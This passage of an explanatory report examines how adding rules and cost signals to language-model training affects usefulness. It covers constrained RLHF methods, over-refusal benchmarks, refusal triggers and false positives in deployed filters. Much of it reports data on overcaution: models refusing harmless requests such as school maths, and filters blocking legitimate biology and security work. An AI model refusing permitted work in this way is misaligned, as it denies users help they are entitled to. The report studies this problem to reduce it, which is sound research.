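of its tasks. That is 92% with one rule, 84.5% with five and 84% with 16. The loss stops growing because there are no fragile tasks left to lose. Joint compliance has no such floor, because any response can break each new rule.

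Qi and colleagues' other results support this explanation. For 15 of the smaller models, they measured retention with only one of the five rules at a time. The last column below shows the product of the five retention rates, which is roughly the retention we would expect if each rule caused failures independently.

| Task | One rule, average | All five rules | Five rules if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
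| Mathematics | 89% | 87% | 57% |
| Multi-fact questions | 74% | 68% | 22% |
| Programming | 80% | 64% | 33% |

The five rules together reduce performance far less than they would if their effects were independent, so different rules must often cause the model to fail the same tasks. In mathematics, one rule causes nearly all the loss. Part of that loss is probably a one-off effect of changing the prompt, since the longer wording also produced it.

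Programming is different because the loss keeps growing. In *SWE-IF*, Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave 31 models one to five rules on, for example, line length, documentation and error handling. They compared success on all tasks, not only those already solved, which avoids the selection problem. These are the results for two models on programming contest problems. Task loss is the fall in the number of problems solved, as a share of the number solved without rules.

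| Rules | Kimi K2: task loss | Kimi K2: joint compliance | GPT-5: task loss | GPT-5: joint compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 63% | 1.7% | 82% |
| 2 | 15.5% | 42% | 2.1% | 69% |
| 3 | 16.1% | 28% | 3.3% | 55% |
| 4 | 15.5% | 19% | 7.2% | 47% |
| 5 | 16.4% | 12% | 6.8% | 41% |

Kimi K2's loss in task performance levelled off after two rules, but GPT-5's jumped at the fourth. On more everyday programming tasks, the average loss across all the models rose from 2.5% with one rule to 5.8% with five, so the first rule reduced performance about three times as much as each later rule did on average. Some models lost nothing, and Claude 4 Opus solved about 2% more of these tasks with five rules than with none.

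Models may also maintain task performance by ignoring some of the rules, which would make task performance fall more slowly and joint compliance fall faster. When Zhong and colleagues let the models write a program first and then added the rules one at a time, joint compliance on the everyday tasks was 3 to 4.5 points higher, but the average task loss with five rules rose from 5.8% to 9.3%. The extra loss may come from errors introduced by repeated editing rather than from better compliance.

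Qi and colleagues conclude that five rules are enough to test how well a model withstands added constraints. That is reasonable when the rules require certain words in mathematics answers, but less safe for programming. A rule about names and a rule about error handling can break a program in different ways, so a sixth rule may cause failures that the first five did not.

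## How does training combine several cost signals, and what does each method give up?

A developer can train a model to follow rules instead of listing them in the prompt. Training has to favour some responses over others, so a single procedure must combine helpfulness with every cost signal. In this invented example, a model can respond to a request in three ways, each with a helpfulness score and a cost score between 0 and 1.

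| Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed answer | 1 | 0.8 |
| Cautious answer | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Refusal | 0.2 | 0 |

The next table shows which response each rule favours if there is no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

| Rule | Favoured response | Average helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness − 0.5 × cost | Detailed | 1 |
| Helpfulness − 1 × cost | Cautious | 0.6 |
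| Helpfulness − 5 × cost | Refusal | 0.2 |
| Average cost at most 0.24 | 20% detailed, 80% cautious | 0.68 |
| The same limit with 90% confidence, based on 100 responses | 15% detailed, 85% cautious | 0.66 |
| Cost of every response at most 0.24 | Cautious | 0.6 |
| Cost of every response at most 0.05 | Refusal | 0.2 |
| Helpfulness × (1 − cost) | Cautious | 0.6 |

### A fixed weighted sum

The simplest method gives each score a weight and adds the results:

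total reward = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ,

where a cost signal enters with a minus sign. Training then maximises the total as if it were a single reward. *SAW* (2026), which proposes changing the weights during training, describes fixed weights as standard practice. The survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) lists several models trained on combined rewards. One is Kimi k1.5, whose reward included automatic checks, a reward model's score and a score for length.

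In the example, the detailed answer scores highest if the weight on cost is below 0.57, the cautious answer if it is between 0.57 and 4, and the refusal if it is above 4. The developer never states how much harm is acceptable, and has to train a model to find out how much harm a given weight allows.

A weighted sum also counts overlapping signals more than once. Suppose a developer gives one cost signal a weight of 0.5, then adds a second signal that scores every response identically, also with a weight of 0.5. The total weight on cost is then 1, so training favours a cautious response instead of a detailed one. With nine such signals, it favours a refusal. Adding a duplicate threshold, however, does not change the best solution.

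### A limit on average cost

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, replaced the fixed weight with a limit. They asked people to compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and to label a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. People agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, compared with 61.7% when asked for one overall preference.

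The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness comparisons and a cost model on the harmlessness comparisons and safety labels. The labels teach the cost model to give harmful responses a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost. Ideally, no response would have a positive cost, but this is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning. Dai and colleagues therefore settled for

maximise average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

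where a larger d makes the limit stricter.

Training alternates between improving the model on reward minus λ × cost and adjusting the multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to models that also handle images, gives this update:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost − threshold),

where α sets the step size. In the example, if λ is 0.5, α is 0.1 and the model always gives the detailed answer, the average cost exceeds the threshold of 0.24 by 0.56. The update raises λ by about 2.8%. Once the average cost is below the threshold, λ falls again.

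Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, for three rounds, and its share of harmful responses on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than the original, by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons. The original model had not been through RLHF, so this gain includes the benefit of training for helpfulness, and the constraint may have reduced that benefit.

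Safe RLHF also tests seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 improved both goals less than the adjustable multiplier did. In theory, however, a fixed weight equal to the right multiplier leads to the same best model. The adjustable multiplier's advantage must therefore come from finding a better weight than the seven tested, or from changing the weight during training.

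The rate of severe failures that a limit on average cost allows on risky requests depends on the mix of requests. Suppose the cost signal is −1 for a harmless response and 9 for a severe failure. An average limit of zero then allows severe failures in up to 10% of responses. If half of the requests are risky and all the failures occur there, the model can fail on 20% of risky requests. If the developer adds harmless requests until only a quarter are risky, the same limit allows failures on 40% of the risky ones.

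### A limit that holds with high confidence

A model can also meet the limit during training by luck. The 2025 method of Chittepu and colleagues guards against this by dividing the prompts into two sets. It trains a model on one set under the stricter limit

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ,

where K grows with the required confidence and shrinks as the samples get larger. It then tests the model on the other set. If a statistical upper bound on the average cost exceeds τ, the method returns "no solution found" instead of a model, and the developer might go back to the original one.

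The method then has a probability of at most δ, which the developer chooses, of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ. The proof assumes that the estimated average cost is normally distributed and that users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The guarantee covers only the average, so the model can still occasionally fail badly.

How much the guarantee means also depends on where the cost model sets zero. Comparisons show only which of two responses is more harmful. Latham and Moharrami point out that adding the same amount to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every comparison unchanged but can change whether the average meets a threshold. Dai and colleagues' safety labels help to fix the zero point. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, so nothing in its training data ties a cost of zero to the boundary between harmless and harmful.

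In 30 trials with δ set to 10%, the high-confidence method never returned a model that the cost model scored as unsafe. A method that failed 10% of the time would do this well in only about 4% of such experiments, so the result supports the guarantee. But every trained model passed the final test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. In another experiment, with one run per threshold, Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest of five thresholds, while the high-confidence method met all five.

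GPT-4 rated the new method's responses more helpful than Safe RLHF's on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. This is surprising, because a stricter limit can't raise the best achievable value of the training objective. The gain may come from differences in how close each training run came to its optimum, or in how far the models drifted from the starting model.

The margin also widens with more signals. To be 90% confident that a model meets ten limits at once, a developer can require 99% confidence for each. With large samples, each margin is then about 1.8 times as wide as the margin for a single limit at 90%.

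### A limit on every example

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, apply limits to individual training examples instead of to an average. In their safety experiment, they start with a helpful but unsafe model and solve this problem:

minimise average drift from the helpful model on safe prompts,
subject to chance of refusal ≥ ε_U for every unsafe prompt,
and chance of refusal ≤ ε_H for every safe prompt.

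The last line prevents the model from becoming safer by refusing harmless requests. The method requires each training prompt to be labelled safe or unsafe in advance, and unlike the rules in the invented example, it has no separate category for a cautious answer.

Each training example has its own multiplier, which rises while that example breaks its limit. The limit therefore carries little weight for examples the model already handles well and more for difficult ones. The problem is not convex for a neural network, so the method also adds a squared penalty for violations, which can extend the theoretical guarantees to more cases.

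The experiment compared this method with an average limit and a fixed penalty, using a small Llama model. The middle column of the table shows the average constraint score in the worst 5% of test examples, where lower is better. Less drift is also better, because it means the model kept more of its original behaviour on safe prompts.

| Method | Worst 5% of examples | Average drift |
|---|---|---|
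| Fixed penalty | 0.32 | 1.9 |
| Limit on the average | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Limit on every example | 0.09 | 0.19 |

When a model refused all the unsafe test prompts, its win rate on ordinary instructions fell by 5% if training had set limits on every example and by 9% with the alternative methods. In a separate task, ranking search results, neither tightening the average limit nor raising the fixed penalty removed the largest violations.

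In theory, limits on every example should reduce usefulness at least as much as an average limit with the same threshold, because any model that meets the first also meets the second. The lower drift with per-example limits must therefore mean that training under the average limit didn't find the best available model, or that the thresholds weren't equivalent. The result also shows that the number of constraints is a poor guide to how much usefulness is lost, since the model with a separate limit for each of the 12,000 safety examples lost less than the one with a single average limit.

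When a limit applies to every example, one mislabelled prompt, or one request that the model can't answer both helpfully and safely, can force a large change or make the problem impossible to solve. In the invented example, lowering the limit on every response from 0.24 to 0.05 replaces the cautious answer with a refusal and reduces average helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.2.

Hounie and colleagues let training loosen individual limits, but add a penalty proportional to the square of the loosening. This penalizes one large exception more than many small ones that add up to the same amount. With limits on every example and no loosening, 96% of responses on a separate safety test were harmless and the drift was 0.20. Allowing some loosening lowered these figures to 77% and 0.12, and a weaker penalty lowered them further to 60% and 0.09.

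### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's safe-completion training, which Yuan and colleagues describe, uses the reward

helpfulness × safety,

with both scores between 0 and 1. A severe violation has a safety score of 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. Borderline violations get partial credit. If safety is 1 minus cost, the detailed answer in the example scores 0.2, the cautious answer 0.54 and the refusal 0.2. OpenAI also counts a clear explanation or a safe alternative as helpful, so a good refusal can earn more than a bare one.

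The developer doesn't have to choose a weight or threshold, but also can't set a limit on harm. If a detailed answer had a safety score of 0.6, its reward of 0.6 would exceed the cautious answer's 0.54, although its cost of 0.4 would be four times as high. A response can therefore still make up for a moderate violation by being more helpful.

In OpenAI's controlled comparison, the model trained this way was as safe as the refusal-trained model on 620 prompts related to biological risks, and its safe responses scored about 0.5 points higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. The gain was more than one point on malicious prompts of all kinds, partly because safety advice scores higher than a flat refusal.

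Human raters who hadn't seen OpenAI's policy judged 90% of the new model's responses to prompts about illicit behaviour safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They also rated a third fewer of its responses clearly unsafe. They found the new model more helpful 53% of the time and less helpful 30%. However, OpenAI's automatic grader scored the new model slightly lower on safety for malicious prompts about illicit behaviour.

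The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of multiplication because OpenAI also changed the supervised examples, which taught the new model to choose between a full answer, a limited answer and a refusal with alternatives. It also doesn't show what would happen with many safety scores, because each prompt in this system has one safety category and one score. Multiplying ten separate safety scores of 0.95 would leave a response with about 60% of its helpfulness score.

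### More thresholds and more error

Each added signal requires choosing another weight or threshold. Trying seven weights for one signal takes seven training runs, but trying every combination of seven weights for three signals takes 343. Training can adjust the weight automatically by using a multiplier, but someone still has to set the threshold.

A developer can avoid this by combining several requirements in one signal, as Dai and colleagues did with 14 categories of harm. But a single limit on the average lets very harmless responses in one category offset violations in another.

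Every cost signal also has errors. Dai and colleagues' first cost model correctly classified 95.6% of test responses as safe or unsafe. Accuracy was about 85% for the models in the next two rounds, after the researchers had added prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. If ten cost models were each right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, all ten would be right about only 20% of responses. In practice, many errors would probably coincide, but a developer can't assume that adding signals makes the overall judgement more accurate.

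More data reduces these errors slowly. In Latham and Moharrami's theory, the bound on a scoring model's error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes about four times as many comparisons. Dividing a fixed labelling budget among more signals therefore makes the model for each one less accurate.

### Multipliers that oscillate

Adjustable multipliers may never settle. In the invented example, training pushes the model towards the detailed answer whenever λ is below 0.57. The average cost is then 0.8, above the limit of 0.24, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.57, training pushes the model towards the cautious answer, the average cost falls to 0.1 and λ starts to fall. Over a long run, the model may give the detailed answer about 20% of the time, which is the right mixture, but at any one moment it gives only detailed answers or only cautious ones.

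In *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) explain that standard theory guarantees only that the average over all training steps approaches the optimum, but developers usually release the model from the last step. In a simple problem with no drift penalty, the standard updates spiral away from the solution. The drift penalty makes the model's behaviour change more smoothly, but it doesn't guarantee that the last step approaches the optimum.

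The remedy is to predict the next change in the model and the multipliers and use that prediction in the actual update. If the developer can choose any probability distribution over responses, the last step then converges to the optimum. For a neural network, it converges to a region around the optimum whose size depends on estimation errors and on how closely the network can represent the best solution.

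Adding constraints can slow training. Li and colleagues prove convergence for settings in which the penalty on each update grows with the square root of the number of constraints, so with four times as many constraints, the multipliers move about half as far in response to the same violation. These settings are sufficient for convergence, but larger steps may also work in practice.

### Looking for a shared direction of improvement

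A signal's gradient is the direction of change in the model's weights that improves that signal fastest. The gradients of two signals can oppose each other, so a step that improves one makes the other worse. Pareto methods search for a step that improves every signal at once. They stop at a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves them all.

The best-known method, MGDA, finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradients for helpfulness and safety are (3, 1) and (−1, 1). Their simple average is (1, 1), which improves helpfulness but leaves safety unchanged. The shortest weighted average is (0, 1), with a quarter of the weight on helpfulness, and it improves both equally.

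Adding a signal can never lengthen this shortest average, because the method can always give the new gradient zero weight, but it can greatly shorten the average. If a third signal has the gradient (0, −1), the shortest average is zero and training stops, since no step can improve all three. The developer doesn't control where on the range of possible trade-offs training stops, and the model may still be breaking a safety limit when it does.

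He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, estimate that MGDA's search needs about a trillion operations per step for ten signals and ten billion model weights. A modern graphics processor can do that in well under a second, so computing and storing ten separate gradients is probably the larger burden. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) describes the resources this requires as prohibitive for large language models, especially in reinforcement learning.

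PAMA, a method from He and Maghsudi, avoids most of this work by comparing how much better than expected a response scores on each signal. It ignores results that are worse than expected and gives all the weight to the signal with the smallest gain. If this rule applies to each response separately, the model learns only from responses that are better than expected on every signal. With ten independent signals, each with a 50% chance of a gain, that is about one response in 1,000.

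PAMA did better than a fixed weighted sum when He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, a very small model, to write positive film reviews of a suitable length. But *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) found that newer models with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters failed to learn when trained with PAMA. In the same paper's tests, the accuracy of models trained with MGDA on mathematics problems fell by up to 42 percentage points from its peak.

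Changing the reward weights during training takes less compute but can't remove a real conflict between objectives. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), shorter answers were consistently less accurate for two 8-billion-parameter models, and adjusting the weights helped little.

### Does adding a signal reduce usefulness?

To test directly how adding constraints in training affects usefulness, researchers would train the same model several times on the same data, adding one equally strict cost signal each time. None of these studies does that.

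Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve maths problems, first with a reward for accuracy alone and then with equally weighted rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. Early in training, accuracy was 51% with one reward and 47% with three, but by the end it was 53.5% with one and 35.9% with three. The fall from peak accuracy was 5.9 points with one reward and 14.1 with three, so unstable training alone doesn't explain the loss.

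The experiment changes both the number of signals and the weight on accuracy, which has all the weight in one version and a third in the other. The researchers also tested a method that raises a signal's weight when training seems to be neglecting it. At the method's strongest setting, accuracy had 74% of the weight by the end of training, and final accuracy rose from 35.8% to 43.5%, though conciseness fell somewhat. This recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the lower weight caused a large part of the loss.

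Lu and Jiang's theory shows how several signals can together reduce usefulness even if each has a small weight. After a small training step, a signal's average score changes in proportion to its covariance with the total reward. Covariance is positive when two scores tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the three responses in the invented example are equally likely, the covariance between helpfulness and the total reward is

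0.107 × (1 − total weight on cost).

Suppose several cost signals score the responses alike and each has a weight of 0.3. The first training step still raises average helpfulness with three signals, but lowers it with four. Signals that scored the responses differently could have a smaller effect, or even raise helpfulness.

How much a method gives up also depends on the model. Across ten training methods and three small models, accuracy fell substantially while another score improved in 19 of 30 runs, 18 of them on the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three scores. In a summarisation test with another model, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. They became more faithful to the source but covered far less of it, so a model can score well on an easy requirement by doing less of the task.

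These rewards concern style and task quality rather than safety, and the experiment compares only one signal with three. *MPO* (2025), which combines models trained for different objectives, also varied the number of signals by removing one of three objectives at a time. The score for the removed objective fell significantly, so each signal had an effect. To measure how much adding a signal lowers the other scores, one would need to compare the scores for the two remaining objectives with and without it.

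## How much over-refusal does safety training cause, and does it grow with the number of rules?

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and the models then tend to refuse some harmless ones too.

### Measuring over-refusal

To measure over-refusal, researchers collect harmless requests that look dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of asking how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on these alone, so a good test also includes harmful requests. XSTest, an early test by Röttger and colleagues, has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

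OR-Bench, which Cui and colleagues used to compare 32 models, contains 80,000 automatically generated prompts across ten categories of request that models commonly reject (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*). It also has a smaller set of prompts that are hard even for strong models, and a set of toxic prompts to identify models that answer everything.

*AOR-Bench* (2026) measures over-refusal in models that take audio. Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of its harmless requests, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. When the researchers added a written description of the background, the average refusal rate fell for every model, so some of the refusals probably came from misjudging the context.

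A single score that combines results for harmless and harmful requests can mislead. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of harmless requests that the model answers and the share of its answers that go to harmless requests. On a test with equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests, a model that answered everything would score 0.67. A version of Llama that Kim and Kim trained in the usual way answered 2% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, and it scored only 0.56. By this measure, a model with no safeguards would look better.

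Studies also differ in what they count as a refusal, which makes their rates hard to compare. Xue and colleagues search for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", while Kim and Kim use a language model to judge responses and also count partial refusals and overly cautious answers. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a scale from 1, a direct answer, to 5, a response that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. A response that hedges or leaves out key details gets a 2, though a phrase search would usually miss it.

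### Test prompts and ordinary requests

Researchers choose test prompts that models are likely to refuse, so the results overstate how often a model refuses in ordinary use. Xue and colleagues trained one version of Llama 3 with reinforcement learning, using general-purpose examples of harmless requests. It then refused 98.5% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, but only 6.7% of a set of general requests and no school-level maths problems.

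Suppose one harmless request in 200 resembles the hard prompts. A model that refused all of these and no others would refuse 0.5% of harmless requests. The average user would rarely notice, but someone who works in computer security or toxicology might send such requests all day.

### Refusals by recent Claude models

Leading models refuse few harmless requests, even on sensitive topics. In Anthropic's tests of such requests on three models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23%, Opus 4.1 refused 0.13% and Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.05%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with stricter and looser filters, reports that Mythos 5.1 also "rarely over-refused" benign requests on sensitive topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model the same way.

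A model with a low over-refusal rate can be less safe. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. In Anthropic's agentic tests, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model compared, but it also refused malicious requests least often. By contrast, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 on security-related coding tests, but also refused more harmless ones.

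The trade-off between harmlessness and over-refusal isn't fixed, however. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Better training can apparently improve a model's judgement about which requests are harmful, not just change how readily it refuses.

These results mostly cover refusals by the model itself, not blocks by its filters. In June 2026, Anthropic described over-refusal by Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as very low in the areas that its usage policy covers. Yet Anthropic had deliberately launched Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. A biologist who relied on the first result would have expected the product to answer far more questions than it did.

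### How harmless wording comes to trigger refusals

Harmful requests usually contain a lot of harmless wording. Xue and colleagues give the example of a user who wants help making a fake testimonial video. "Can you help me" and "create a video" are harmless, but training pairs the whole request with a refusal, so the model can learn to associate these phrases with refusing. They call these phrases refusal triggers.

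To find the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a request for help opening one legally and securely. GPT-4o then reworded the harmless version at three levels, each further from the original wording.

The training minimised

α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests,

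where the loss measures how far the model is from giving the desired response. For a harmful request, that is a refusal, and for a harmless one, it is a helpful answer. An α of 1 means that the model learns only from harmful requests. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 that others had modified to refuse very little then refused the harmless rewrites.

| Request | Before safety training | α = 1 | α = 0.2 |
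|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Loose paraphrase | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

With an α of 1, the model refuses nearly everything, so that column is of little use for judging the effect of wording. With an α of 0.2, refusals fall from 71% to 45% as the wording moves away from the training requests, as the explanation predicts. Xue and colleagues also compared the model's internal representations of general requests with those of the triggers, and found that the requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered.

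As a remedy, the researchers propose training the model to answer the triggers helpfully. They made 248 such examples and compared them with about 22,000 general harmless examples from Alpaca, a standard training set. These are the results for the same version of Llama 3 after supervised fine-tuning.

| Test | Before safety training | General examples | Trigger examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
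| School-level maths refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI requests answered | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% |

The trigger examples greatly reduced over-refusal, but the model still refused more harmless requests on every test than it had before safety training. It also answered harmful requests more often than it did with general examples. This increase was larger with reinforcement learning than with supervised fine-tuning, going from 8.2% of SORRY-Bench requests with general examples to 25.3% with trigger examples.

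The comparison probably overstates how much the trigger examples would help in practice. School-level maths problems contain little that resembles a harmful request, so a model that refuses 96% of them seems to have learned to refuse almost anything, and no developer would release it. The trigger examples clearly prevented this, but the experiment doesn't show how much they would help a model that already refuses few harmless requests.

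How closely the trigger examples match the harmful wording matters more than how many there are. When the researchers replaced them with loose paraphrases, refusals of general requests rose from 21.1% to 60.3%, while the share of harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered fell from 8.0% to 4.2%. The remedy therefore works partly by making the model answer more requests of both kinds.

### Training on reasons without refusal statements

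Kim and Kim changed the refusals in the training data instead of the requests. A typical refusal has a stock statement, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a reason, such as the danger to other people. Kim and Kim trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied which parts of the refusal they included. The table compares training on both parts with training on the reason alone.

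| Test | Llama 3.1 8B, statement and reason | Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | Mistral 7B, statement and reason | Mistral 7B, reason only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless XSTest prompts refused | 61% | 29% | 51% | 25% |
| Harmless OKTest prompts refused | 59% | 40% | 45% | 23% |
| Harmful AdvBench requests answered | 2% | 2% | 1% | 4% |
| Harmful MaliciousInstruct requests answered | 2% | 6% | 0% | 6% |
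| Harmful requests answered, average of four adversarial tests | 21% | 20% | 16% | 15% |

Removing the statement roughly halved false refusals on XSTest. The models answered a few more direct harmful requests, but did no worse on requests phrased to get past safety training. General abilities, such as arithmetic and common-sense reasoning, changed little on average.

Reasons that named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, reduced over-refusal further than generic ones, such as that "this kind of behavior" is illegal. With specific reasons, the Llama model refused 20% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 34% with generic ones. However, it also answered 5% of the harmful requests in MaliciousInstruct, compared with 2%.

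The statement seems to increase false refusals partly because it is always the same and comes first. Moving it to the end of the refusal lowered false refusals on XSTest from 61% to 40%. Using 15 differently worded statements lowered them to 45%. Even a friendly opening raised them. When every reason began with "Thank you for asking!", false refusals rose from 29% to 56%. A fixed opening may let a single risky word determine the response before the model has taken account of the rest of the request.

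Kim and Kim checked this by measuring which words in harmless XSTest prompts most affected the Llama model's response. After training on reasons alone, the most influential words were meaningful parts of the request in 78 of 79 cases. With the usual format, they were meaningful parts in only 7 cases, and in 48 the model relied on risky words such as "kill".

Like OpenAI's safe-completion training, this method gives the model something more informative to learn than a flat refusal. The main results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that had not previously learned to follow instructions. A large model with extensive safety training may gain less.

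### What another risk category adds

The experiments so far vary the strictness or form of safety training, not the number of rules. Changing α changes how much weight the training gives to harmful requests, and removing refusal statements changes what the model learns from the same 256 requests. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes how stricter safety training can raise refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A developer can't infer from these results how adding an eleventh risk category would affect a model already trained on ten.

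To test whether over-refusal grows with the number of rules, a researcher could train copies of the same model on one, two, four and eight categories of harmful request. One version of the experiment could use 100 examples per category, so that the total amount of safety data grows with the number of categories. A second version could keep the total at 800 examples, which would leave fewer for each category as more were added. Comparing the two would help to separate the effect of the number of categories from the effect of the amount of data. The researcher would also need to measure over-refusal separately for each category, because an average could hide a large increase in one of them.

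In a smaller experiment, Kim and Kim chose five risky words and trained a separate model for each. They used the same 256 harmful requests to train all five, but for each model they included the refusal statement only with the roughly 51 requests that contained that model's word. They then tested every model on 50 harmless requests for each word.

| Word in harmless request | Refused, no statements in training | Refused, statement tied to this word | Refused, statement tied to another word |
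|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 20% | 30% | 14–20% |
| Kill | 18% | 24% | 14–20% |
| Money | 40% | 64% | 58% |
| Steal | 36% | 48% | 30–36% |
| Shoot | 12% | 28% | 10–12% |

Tying the statement to a word raised false refusals for that word by 6 to 24 percentage points. For four of the words, tying it to a different word had no such effect. This suggests that adding a risk category mainly increases refusals of harmless requests that resemble it.

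"Money" is an exception that Kim and Kim don't discuss. Refusals of harmless requests about money rose by 18 points in all four models whose statement was tied to another word. This may be real spillover, but all four comparisons use the same model without statements as the baseline. If that model by chance refused unusually few requests about money, all four increases would be overestimates.

The experiment also adds only one word at a time, so it doesn't show whether the effects of several words add up. With refusal triggers, there is some reason to expect that some effects add up and others don't. "Can you help me" can appear in harmful requests of every kind, so a model might learn to associate it with refusal from the first category, and the tenth would strengthen that association little. The names of chemicals or hacking tools are specific to their categories, so their effects should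 accumulate. Over-refusal would then grow with the number of categories, but less than proportionally. These experiments don't test that prediction directly.

The number of written rules is an even poorer guide to over-refusal. Anthropic added exemptions to the rules of Fable 5's biology filter, each arguably another rule, and the filter then diverted far fewer requests. *AOR-Bench* also found that system prompts with instructions to scrutinise requests increased refusals by some models, but had little effect on others or even reduced refusals in certain categories.

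### False positives in a deployed filter

Filters add their own errors to the model's. Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs. When a filter flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user received a notice. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

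This figure includes sessions in which a filter correctly stopped a dangerous request, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false positive. Because it counts sessions instead of requests, the error rate per request can be much lower. If a filter wrongly flags 0.25% of harmless requests, and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 4.9% of sessions that contain 20 harmless requests.

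The rate also varies by subject, which an average over all users doesn't show. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and all the tasks in the ProgramBench test. Vals AI found that the filters stopped nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The rate across all sessions can still be below 5%, because most people rarely ask about these subjects.

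Filters can also affect work outside the subjects they cover. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Fable 5.1, reports a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks. In a footnote to the results, Anthropic attributes the gap to the cybersecurity filters, although paddo says the tasks don't involve cybersecurity. The two versions have the same weights, so the comparison isolates the effect of the filters well.

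A false positive can affect later answers too. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, after a switch the conversation stays with the older model until the user changes it back. The filters also check files, search results and stored memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. The filters therefore have many more chances to make a mistake when an agent reads hundreds of documents than when a person asks one question.

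How strict these filters are depends partly on how capable the model is. Anthropic gave Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter a wider safety margin because the model was better at cyberattacks. Fable 5.1's filters still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but they were more likely to trigger than Opus 5's. Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents as an upgrade, still has strong filters for biology and cybersecurity. As its models improve, a developer may therefore have to block more harmless requests without adding any rules, unless its filters become more accurate just as quickly.

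### Running several filters together

If a system blocks every request that any filter flags, and each filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests, the total share of harmless requests it blocks depends on how much the filters' errors overlap. The same is true when several rules exclude useful answers.

| Filters | All flag the same requests | Independent errors | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
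| 4 | 1% | 3.9% | 4% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39.5% | 50% |

As with other constraints, a developer can hold total over-refusal to 1% by dividing that 1% among the filters. Each filter would then block a request only at a higher score, so it would miss more harmful requests.

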